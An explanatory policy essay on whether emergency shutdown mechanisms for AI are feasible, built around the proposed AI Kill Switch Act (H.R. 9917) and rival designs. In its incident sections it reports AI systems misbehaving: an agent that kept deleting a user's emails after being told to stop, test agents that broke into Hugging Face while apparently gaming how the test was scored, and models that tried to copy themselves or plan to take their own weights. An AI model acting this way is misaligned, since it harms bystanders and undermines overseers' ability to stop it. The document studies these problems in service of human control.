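# The political and economic feasibility of emergency shutdown mechanisms for computers

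## What an emergency shutdown mechanism is and what adopting one takes

An emergency shutdown mechanism, or kill switch, is the equipment, software and procedures people use to quickly stop a computer system that is doing serious harm or is about to. Newspapers and politicians often use "kill switch" more loosely. USA Today, in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, calls it a catch-all phrase for any guardrail that could prevent or disrupt unwanted action by an AI program. This definition includes measures such as having a person approve each request for access, which may prevent harm but do not stop a system that is already running.

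A familiar example of an emergency shutdown mechanism is the stop button on a factory machine. If a conveyor belt catches a worker's sleeve, someone hits the red button, which cuts power to the motor and stops the belt. This works because there is one machine with one power supply, the person who sees the danger can reach the button and doesn't need permission to press it, and a needless press loses only a few minutes of production.

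A computer service that runs over a network is harder to stop. The first reason The Indian Express (2026) gives for why many experts think kill switches for AI are impractical is that there is no single place to switch it off, because the service runs in many copies on thousands of machines, in data centres (buildings full of servers) around the world. Engineers have also designed it to keep running. When a server fails, another takes over its work, and when the grid fails, batteries and generators power the building. These backups protect customers from accidents, but they also make a deliberate stop harder. Stopping the service can also affect others that depend on it. Gary Barlet, an executive at the security company Illumio, told ITPro, for *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, that a model's sudden absence could disrupt overnight the work of firms that rely on it. Unlike a factory worker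 who stops a belt, someone who stops a widely used AI model mostly won't have a fair idea of what else will stop.

### The parts of an AI system

Much of the argument over AI kill switches is confused because people disagree about what the switch would stop. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, offers working definitions. An AI model is a program, often trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or doing things on the web, with little or no human oversight.

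A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Training is the process that sets the weights, and inference is running the model to produce answers or actions. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A company that keeps its weights to itself and runs the model on servers it controls can switch the model off, but the developer of an open-weight model has published the weights and cannot switch off copies held by others.

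Besides a model, an agent needs a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and decides which actions the agent can take, as Homeland Security News Wire explains in *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code, can run anywhere on the internet, and can connect to another company's model when the first connection fails. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. Even without a guarantee, a switch that stops most agents is still useful, and an agent that loses the strongest models and has to continue with a weaker one can probably do less damage. But Nguyen is right that a switch at one company stops that company's model, and stops the agent only if no other model can replace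 it.

### Where people can stop a system

How hard a shutdown is depends on its scale. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that shutting down one building could be "trivially easy", by pulling a plug or blocking the internet connection. A system spread over many buildings and companies has six points at which somebody could step in.

- User account: the provider locks out one customer, or withdraws the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that an agent needs to get into other systems. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, already sells a product that halts a single request, session or agent, or a whole company's account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).
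- Running model or program: the provider ends inference and the model stops answering anybody, or whoever runs the harness ends that and one agent stops.
- Facility: the staff of a data centre switch off its servers.
- Network: an operator cuts the link between the machines and the internet. The program may go on running, but it can no longer reach anything outside.
- Electricity: a utility cuts the supply to the building, which takes no help from the people inside, though their generators may keep the servers going.
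- Chip: the manufacturer builds in a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function that limits or stops the chip's use under set conditions. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid authorisation, so that withholding it would cut off the computing an AI system needs.

Mechanisms lower on this list tend to stop more machines, but they also affect more people who have nothing to do with the emergency and require more parties to agree. Closing an account involves a provider and a customer. Axios reports that the chip proposal would need coordination among the countries with access to such chips.

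A graduated response, a series of steps from slowing or restricting a system to stopping it entirely, can limit the damage to bystanders. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists throttling the rate of inference, disabling one capability, suspending the system, and shutting it down. It also includes moving whatever depends on the system to a backup or to an earlier version of the system, a step with no equivalent in factories.

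### Capability, authority and willingness

Stopping a system takes shutdown capability, shutdown authority and willingness. Shutdown capability is the technical ability to stop the system. Shutdown authority is the legal right to order a shutdown. Willingness is the readiness of those with the capability or authority to use it, often against their own interests. On the factory floor one worker has all three, but in a networked service different organisations may hold them, and a shutdown can fail if any one is missing.

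Early in 2026, Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, watched her own agent begin to delete her emails in bulk. It was her agent and she wanted it to stop, so all she lacked, for a while, was the capability. She repeatedly told it to stop, but the deletions continued until she did what Fortune (2026) calls the digital equivalent of pulling the plug. Her instructions were only requests to the model and gave her no control over whether it stopped.

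Tsipursky worries about a less visible version of the same failure. He argues in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* that stopping the interface an operator can see means little if a queued change, or a task the agent has handed to another program, can still execute. He proposes a drill in which an employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes and withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded all of this. On this view, an organisation that has never run the drill does not know whether it can fully stop an agent.

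A shutdown order can affect more users than it names if the developer has no way to single those users out. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order became in effect a worldwide shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts the episode in a summary of an essay by Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the government has enormous power of this kind and no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

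A utility can disconnect a building's electricity, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that if an AI system escaped control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could cut its power both quickly and legally.

Willingness is the hardest of these to observe in advance. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page of the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, claims that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. Its evidence is that companies saw models plan to steal their own weights and found reasons to dismiss each case, such as that the test was contrived. The site argues for one side, and some of those reasons may have been sound, but the people who judged the warnings worked for the companies that would have lost money by heeding them.

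OpenAI has since adopted a rule that depends less on responders' willingness to stop a system. Axios reports that when the company's monitoring flags an agent that seems to be doing something dangerous, responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A responder who is still undecided by then therefore has to stop the agent. However, OpenAI set this rule itself and can change it.

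Current proposals in the United States separate the ability to shut a system down from the authority to order a shutdown. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after what the bill calls a "covered incident". The company would have to maintain the switch and carry out the order, and officials would get no direct access to its servers, as Anadolu Agency explains in *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The German broadcaster DW points out that even if the bill passed, it would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. In California, an expert panel recommended that state officials have the power to order a shutdown when companies refuse to act, and separately that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous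 OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

Private arrangements leave similar gaps. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* treats it as unclear whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT would shut down an AI agent in purchased software. Developers also do not agree on when to shut a system down. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that companies' published safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalating a risk. Loss of control here means that people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system, so a late decision to shut it down may have no effect.

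### Two senses of feasibility

A kill switch is technically feasible if engineers can build one that works, and politically and economically feasible if the people who must pay for it, cooperate with it and put up with it will do so.

Whether a shutdown is technically possible depends on the system. In June, Anthropic responded to the Commerce order by withdrawing models it hosts from all its users, which suggests that a company can do this. Those models were not resisting, though, and researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system built to evade them. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divides catastrophic cases into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. A switch would not help in the impossible cases, so he calls for investing beforehand in making society harder for an AI to attack.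 Politics and money matter most in the costly cases. Colgan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that somebody can identify, as the one where officials would most want to cut the power.

In that middle range, a mechanism can be well engineered and still not be adopted. Adoption requires a developer to pay for building it and for continuing drills, data centres, utilities, regulators and perhaps foreign governments to cooperate, and customers to accept an interruption that may prove unnecessary. The mechanism also has to be kept in working order through years when nobody needs it.

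### The dispute in 2026

Emergency shutdown became an urgent question in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that outages in email, air travel and banking added to the alarm in November, though the Trump administration denies that they are linked. By then, six technology chiefs had signed a voluntary accord with the president, and the Democrats had won Congress. This will give them a new chance to legislate, the Associated Press reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

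One of the three main positions on what to do is to require shutdown mechanisms by law. Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a bill to do this. In a statement from Lieu's office, his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, says that keeping people able to control the technology they build is a matter of stewardship.

Others would leave the mechanisms to the companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, accepts that firms may sometimes need to shut down their own systems. But he told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that a federal mandate would create a false baseline of safety, which companies would meet and then stop trying to exceed.

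The remaining group wants limits built into chips, backed by agreements between countries, because a national law applies only within one country. The licensing scheme is one such proposal. In another, more than two dozen researchers proposed in October that manufacturers replace today's AI chips for perhaps ten years with chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Two of them describe the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. The plan would do more to hold back future models than to stop one that is already running.

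These positions differ on cost, cooperation and how users would react. They disagree about how much it costs to build a mechanism, keep it ready and use it, and whether that cost is small compared with the harm or large enough to drive firms out. Cooperation matters to everyone, but the advocates of chips need it from rival governments, while those who trust the companies need it mainly from the companies. Users may tolerate an interrupted service, or they may press for the switch to stay off.

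The last question is whether adoption requires an incident first and, if so, how serious it must be. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced days after a breach but was still in committee four months later. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor hoped to pass it before the session ended.

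## The case for requiring shutdown mechanisms by law

The argument for a law starts with companies' financial incentive to keep their models running. A company that stops its own model loses revenue at once and may lose some customers to a competitor. If it keeps the model running and the model does damage, much of the loss falls on other people. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July, for example, they broke into another company, Hugging Face.

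Suppose, with invented numbers, that shutting down a model would cost its developer $10 million, and that leaving it on carries a one in ten chance of $500 million in damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so shutting down is better for society as a whole. But if the developer thinks lawsuits would make it pay only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $5 million, and it loses less by leaving the model on. The people in charge may shut it down anyway, but supporters of a law don't want to depend on that.

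Making developers pay for all the damage would also correct this calculation, without requiring a kill switch. But liability is a weak deterrent when the damage exceeds the company's assets or when nobody can trace it to a particular model, and compensation cannot reverse a death.

Some companies have also promised to stop their systems, as OpenAI did with its 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious agents. The temptation to relax that rule will be greatest when pausing is most expensive. The federal arrangements are voluntary too. In June, President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to let the government test their models' hacking abilities before release, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. A legal duty would also bind a company's competitors, at least those selling in the same country, so no company could win customers by refusing to stop.

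The last argument is that nobody can improvise a shutdown capability in an emergency. The best evidence is the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June. The order applied to foreign users and even, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so Americans lost the models too. A company cannot set up identity checks for every user in the hours after an order arrives.

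### What the sponsors and their allies say

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also criticize the government's current legal powers. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) notes that developers of powerful models have no obligation to keep a working means of intervening, and that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. Export controls are mainly meant to keep technology from leaving the country, so they are poorly suited to a model that is doing harm at home, and in June they affected American users only by accident.

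Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, one of the groups behind the bill, argues in the same press release that a mandate would help developers. He says that cars can go fast because they have brakes, and that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors can't. If he is right, developers already have a commercial reason to build the switch, and it is less clear why they need a law. His argument is stronger if customers cannot tell whether a switch works, which is plausible when nobody outside the company can examine the software. A legal standard backed by inspections would then let a careful developer prove that its switch works, but the bill requires an audit only after a shutdown order.

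The release also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters, including majorities of both parties, supported requiring a shutdown capability. I would expect high support in a poll, because respondents do not lose a service they use by answering. USA Today reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in September that society "might want to eventually pass rules around" kill switches, which is weaker than endorsing a bill.

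### Which companies H.R. 9917 covers

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. Lieu's office has published the text in a print dated 13 July.

Two definitions determine whom the bill affects. A "covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the going US price for cloud computing. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have taken in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

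Using the market price of computing prevents a company with its own chips from claiming a lower internal cost. But if cloud computing gets cheaper, a model can drop below the $100 million threshold without becoming any less capable. Officials can correct for this when the Secretary of Homeland Security updates both definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

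The revenue test leaves larger gaps. The bill doesn't cover a developer's strongest model if only its own staff use it, however dangerous the model is, because it has no sales revenue. The bill may also miss new models. It counts the previous year's revenue "from such technology", which could mean revenue from a single model or from a whole product line. If the Secretary counts each model separately, a new model would be outside the law until at least the January after its release, during the months when its developer has had the least time to learn how it behaves.

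Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to the same article on his office's website. Their developers cannot switch off other people's copies, so requiring them to be able to would amount to a ban on publishing the weights. But when updating the bill's definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how developers make their weights available, and a later rule might try to cover some open-weight models.

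The definition of a covered entity may be too broad. It could include a large software company that builds its product on someone else's model, even though that company can turn off only its own product, not the underlying model.

### What a covered company must be able to do

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to issue a rule requiring four technical capabilities:

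- stopping inference
- ending users' access to the system
- suspending a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk
- shutting the system down.

The company would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

The power to suspend particular accounts is meant to avoid cutting everyone off, but it would not have solved Anthropic's problem in June. Companies can suspend an account without knowing its holder's nationality, and the bill doesn't require them to find it out.

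Under the text in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary must only *consider* requiring the ability to take graduated steps, such as slowing inference, and whether such steps could disrupt critical infrastructure. The press release, however, presents the graduated response as something the Act would establish. Slowing a model down is not one of the four required capabilities, so the Secretary could decide against graduated steps and leave companies able to cut off some or all users, with no intermediate option. Anadolu Agency describes reducing computing power and disabling individual capabilities as things companies would have to be able to do, which is true only if the Secretary decides to require them.

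The supporters' strongest argument is that nobody can improvise a shutdown. If so, companies need to practise one, and the bill's main weakness is that it requires no drill, test or certificate. A company could go years without finding out whether its switch works. CISA would publish standards for shutting down a system, but they would be voluntary and due 180 days after enactment, three months after the deadline for the rule that requires the capability. Requiring a regular drill like the one Tsipursky proposes would be a small change to the bill and would probably improve safety more than the fines would.

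### When the Secretary could order a shutdown

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- Interference: sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The text doesn't say who must do it, so a person would count as well as the AI system.
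- Damage: the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- Concealment: the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control: the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The examples include altering its own safety restrictions and getting access to its own weights without authorisation.

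Supporters tend to describe a broader power than the bill grants. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says in the press release that the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". MacKenzie, writing for the same group in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, describes an authority to require a shutdown in the face of catastrophic risks. In the bill, "credible risk" appears only in the passage on the graduated response that the Secretary must consider. A company might have to be able to act on a credible risk, but the government could not order it to act until something had happened.

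The bill would let the Secretary issue an order without waiting for a disaster. Only the provision on damage requires anybody to be hurt or lose money, and an AI system hiding what it is doing from its monitors would be sufficient grounds for an order. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* is therefore too narrow in saying that the department could step in when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm.

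The definition of loss of control has no minimum severity. Read literally, it could cover an agent that deletes its owner's emails against her wishes, as Summer Yue's did, if the model behind it is large enough. Officials would presumably not shut down a model for that, because the bill requires an order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. But the duty to report has no such limit, so companies might have to report every agent that misunderstands an instruction and acts on its own, and CISA would then have to identify the serious cases.

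The bill also excludes anything that happens in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults) or other structured testing. This exclusion makes sense because a developer that provokes a model into resisting shutdown, to learn how to prevent such resistance, should not face an emergency order for doing so. But the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test. If the whole episode counts as testing, the bill would not have applied to the incident that helped prompt it.

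The government could dispute this reading, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and agents that have got into another company's systems are no longer in one. However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. I think the government has the stronger argument, but it is odd to leave the question for lawyers to settle during an emergency when one more sentence in the bill would settle it.

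The June shutdown of Anthropic's models fits the definition of a covered incident even less well. Commerce feared what hackers might do with the models. As far as public accounts show, the models had not caused damage on that scale, hidden anything or pursued goals of their own. The press release says the bill addresses the problems behind both episodes, but a capability that would be dangerous if misused is not a covered incident. Even under H.R. 9917, a government with the same worry would probably have to use export law again.

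### From the order to the courts

The bill requires a company that receives an order to carry it out "as soon as practicable", without setting a deadline in hours. The company must also preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), notify users as far as it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Officials then check compliance by audit, site inspection or examination of the records, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

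The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition counts as refused. A company could therefore be shut down for a week before its petition is refused, and the official who decides the petition is the one who issued the order. Supporters can fairly reply that if a petition suspended the order, a company could keep a dangerous system running by filing one.

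The company can seek independent review in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal agencies. It has 60 days from the order to file. The bill doesn't specify whether the court can suspend the order while it considers the case, though federal appeals courts ordinarily have that power over agency decisions. The bill also doesn't set a date when an order lapses.

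A company that violates the Act faces a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violates the provisions on emergency orders. Before imposing either penalty, the Secretary must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider factors such as good faith and whether the company disclosed the violation itself. Whether these penalties would exceed the revenue from keeping a model on depends on the company. For a faster remedy, the Secretary can ask the Attorney General to go to court, even before a violation occurs.

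One clause could undo much of this. A violation that results from a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exception makes sense for a missed report, but it applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. Because no test is required, a company might discover that its switch is defective only when an emergency order arrives, and it could still escape any penalty by repairing the switch three weeks later.

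### Other designs

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler law. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He worries about models that improve themselves until people can no longer control them. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy concedes the bill is imperfect but calls it necessary. Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill on 16 September by objecting to Kennedy's request for fast-track passage.

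Kennedy's design would put the switch in place before anyone needed it, so no one would have to improvise one in an emergency. But it would not change who bears the risk, so a developer willing to leave it to others could have an excellent switch and never use it. In return, officials would get no power they could abuse, which matters to people who fear a government that can turn off a company's main product.

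The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would require each very large developer to retain an independent, government-licensed verifier with access to the developer's unredacted records at any time. A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the responsible Secretary, who would consider an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). The referral would come from someone who has seen the evidence, and it could come before anything has happened, whereas H.R. 9917 does not allow an order that early. But 72 hours is a long time if an agent has already escaped its developer's control, and a verifier could lose the developer as a client by making a referral.

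In Britain, a member of Parliament has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would extend shutdown to data centres. Mondaq presents it as a response to the fear that a superintelligent AI could escape human control. A switch at the data centre has an advantage over all the American bills because it works regardless of who developed the model, and it would stop an open-weight copy as surely as a commercial one. However, it may also stop whatever else is running there. Britain could use it only on its own data centres, and American companies dominate the supply of AI.

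The British government has rejected calls for an AI kill switch, Hale (2026) reported on 14 September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The line in the title goes on to say that these superintelligences come from the US, and it expresses the same doubt about acting alone. The amendment is unlikely to pass unless ministers change their minds, because a government with a majority can usually vote down what it opposes.

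California came closest to enacting such a law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before they began training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant halting the training, which H.R. 9917 does not mention, as well as every copy and modified version of the model that the developer controlled. SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off the machines a customer was using to train or run a model, so a second party could stop the system if the developer would not. The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown, though the state's Attorney General could have sued a developer.

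Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Two years later, on 18 September 2026, he signed executive order N-9-26, which sets up an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide and directs it to consider a kill switch, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026). The order imposes no shutdown duty on any company, whereas SB 1047 would have.

### Who orders, what stops, and when

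*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would activate them, what they would shut off, and when using them would be justified.

H.R. 9917 gives the Secretary the power to order a shutdown, but getting that order to someone who can carry it out is harder. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology call such people intervention owners, and point out that the owner may not be the developer. According to *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and their colleagues, an official issuing an order has to work out where the incident is coming from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. H.R. 9917 lets the Secretary give orders only to covered entities. If an agent is running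 on a rented server with a stolen copy of the weights, the people who can stop it are the server's owner and its internet provider, and the bill gives the Secretary no power over either unless they qualify as covered entities.

A company that receives a shutdown order also has to know that it is real. Marlin, a commentator quoted by Computer Weekly, warns that criminals would target the switches to seize one, send a false order or demand a ransom. A forged order that took a widely used model offline would cause much of the same damage as a real emergency. H.R. 9917 doesn't specify how a company should check where an order came from.

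The right target for a shutdown depends on what went wrong. For a criminal misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the person's internet address or access to the model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination. The American proposals concentrate on the developer's own service, which would work better against the criminal than the escaped agent, though their sponsors mostly talk about the escaped agent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute supports H.R. 9917 partly because models in controlled tests have tried to copy themselves to outside servers. That is a good reason to shut a model down early, because once it has copied itself, an order to the developer stops only the original. Marlin notes that even a complete shutdown does not reverse what an agent has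 already set up inside a network it has attacked.

When to order a stop depends partly on the evidence. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred, but the bill doesn't specify how sure the Secretary must be. Concealment is especially hard to determine, because the better a model hides something, the less evidence there is. A law that leaves the standard open lets each Secretary choose whether to wait for proof, which favours the companies and their customers, or to act on suspicion, which favours whoever the system might harm.

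Some of those choices will be wrong. Marlin complains that nobody has defined what happens when a false alarm shuts down something critical. Under H.R. 9917, the company can ask the Secretary to reconsider and can go to court. A hospital or bank that relied on the model could do neither, and the bill provides no compensation for anyone.

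## The case against a legal requirement

Opponents of a shutdown law want different things. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wants less regulation of AI, and Senator Rand Paul wants any regulation to come later. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wants stricter rules than those in H.R. 9917, but of a different kind. Security specialists and civil libertarians worry mainly about who might gain control of the switch. Each objection needs its own answer, because an amendment that satisfies one group can make the bill less acceptable to another.

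### Whether a mandate would stop the emergency

Thierer told Reason that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The timing of the Hugging Face break-in supports him. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI would have had to perform the shutdown, but it did not know it was responsible when a shutdown could still have helped.

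Officials can act quickly once they know who should receive an order. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in June, and the company took both models offline within hours. In July, the slow step was finding out whose system was causing the trouble, and a power to give orders does not speed that up.

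Even a quick shutdown order may fail. The Washington Examiner op-ed *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system changes the passwords on its own servers, locks out their operators, and then attacks air traffic control and the electricity grid. A switch that relied on those passwords would be useless. The op-ed instead favors rigorous testing, security by design and infrastructure that keeps working under attack, which would also help against human attackers.

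Supporters can answer that a company locked out in this way would be breaking the law because it has no shutdown capability, so the law gives it a reason to keep the switch out of the model's reach. This answer is less convincing because the bill doesn't require anyone to test the switch. Their better reply is that most emergencies will be less extreme. Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC in August that closed-weight models were already hacking other companies without authorisation, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). A developer that has not published its model's weights can usually stop the model once it notices the problem. A law that works in those cases still prevents some harm, even if it fails against a system that has seized its own servers.

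Thierer also doubts that July's incident was the kind of emergency the sponsors describe. By most accounts, he says, somebody directed a system to do something, and the system did it and found security holes along the way. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. That is closer to cheating on an exam than to rebellion, which fits Thierer's account fairly well. But nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break into another company, and Hugging Face needed the attack to stop, whatever the reason for it.

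### The "false baseline of safety"

Thierer's other main argument is that companies under a mandate would do only what the law required. He thinks they would compete on safety without one. This argument would apply even if every switch worked.

Even if Thierer is right about how companies behave, a law can reduce the danger if its standard is strict, because most of the danger comes from the least careful developer. Suppose, for illustration, that three developers have a 1%, a 5% and a 20% chance of failing to stop a dangerous model in a given year, and that the failures are independent. The chance that at least one fails is about 25%. If a legal standard brings all three to 5%, that chance falls to about 14%, although the most careful developer has become five times as likely to fail. If the standard is lax and all three settle at 10%, the chance rises to about 27%.

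A legal minimum may not stop companies from doing more. American carmakers have to meet federal crash requirements, and they still advertise high scores in crash tests that go further. Car buyers can look up those scores, but H.R. 9917 would not create public ratings for kill switches, so a developer with an unusually good one would have trouble getting credit for it. Thierer's warning therefore applies to this bill more than it would to one that made companies publish test results.

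He also worries that a mandate would hold back American companies. He points to commercial drones, for which the United States demanded years of approvals and paperwork while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. He says that delivering blood by drone, as people do in parts of Africa, is illegal in America. He overstates this, because federal regulators have allowed some medical drone deliveries since 2019, including at a hospital in North Carolina. The more important weakness in his comparison is that American drone operators needed permission before offering a service, whereas H.R. 9917 would let a developer release a model without asking anyone.

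His point that American law does not govern Chinese systems is harder to answer. Thinh Nguyen, who explained to USA Today how an agent's harness can switch between models, said he could connect to a Chinese model if no American one were available. Supporters can reply that the most capable models currently come from American companies, so an American law would cover the ones that could do the most damage, but that reply gets weaker as foreign models catch up.

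### Writing rules before understanding the technology

When Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act in September, he said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He warned that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to Anews.

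This objection applies more strongly to Kennedy's bill than to H.R. 9917, whose computing and revenue thresholds would exclude a small company's prescription software. Still, a large medical software company that builds on a covered model might fall within the definition. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also revise the definitions every year, so the range of products covered could change after Congress passed the law. Supporters want annual revision because the technology changes quickly, but Paul could fairly call the mandate open-ended, since officials could widen it every year.

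There is some evidence that the government is not ready to write detailed rules. CyberScoop's op-ed *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has yet to finish its security standards for AI agents. If Congress passed H.R. 9917 first, officials would have 90 days to write a binding rule for the technology, possibly before its basic security standards were finished.

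Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, saying that another study could delay action further. Kennedy has a point, because Paul did not say how much Congress would need to know before it could act, and AI may be changing faster than a committee can report. But a study with a deadline would avoid this problem, and so would a narrow law that required companies to be able to stop their models and left the technical details until later.

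The government can also intervene while Congress postpones its own rules, because officials in a hurry will use whatever older law seems closest. In June, the Commerce Department shut off two models without any kill switch law, when, in Paul's view, officials did not yet understand the technology well enough to write one.

### Monitoring instead of a switch

Gates's complaint about kill switches is that they are not enough. He told NBC's *Meet the Press* in late September that he did not oppose having one, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„Adevărata problemă nu e AI-ul care acționează de unul singur*. Some reports make him sound more hostile than he is. Giella, citing the same interview, writes that he wants policymakers to focus on mandatory monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism.

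Gates's reason is that the urgent danger comes from people who misuse AI. He said that small groups can now do what once took the cyberattack teams of the largest countries, according to Financial Express' *Bill Gates warns of ‘billion deaths’*, and he fears bioterrorism as well as hacking. A person planning an attack may use a model that works exactly as its developer intended, so no one would see a reason in the model's behaviour to press the switch. Pressing it would also cut off millions of harmless users to stop one criminal. Gates therefore wants companies to monitor their advanced models and keep records of what people do with them. He told NBC that this "has to be a required thing", as Eastern Eye's *Bill Gates Issues Stark AI Warning* reports, and he expects it to add some costs without greatly slowing the industry.

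Gates opposes both relying on a kill switch and leaving safety to the companies. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in the headline of *'A billion deaths'* that neither a kill switch nor self-regulation will be enough.

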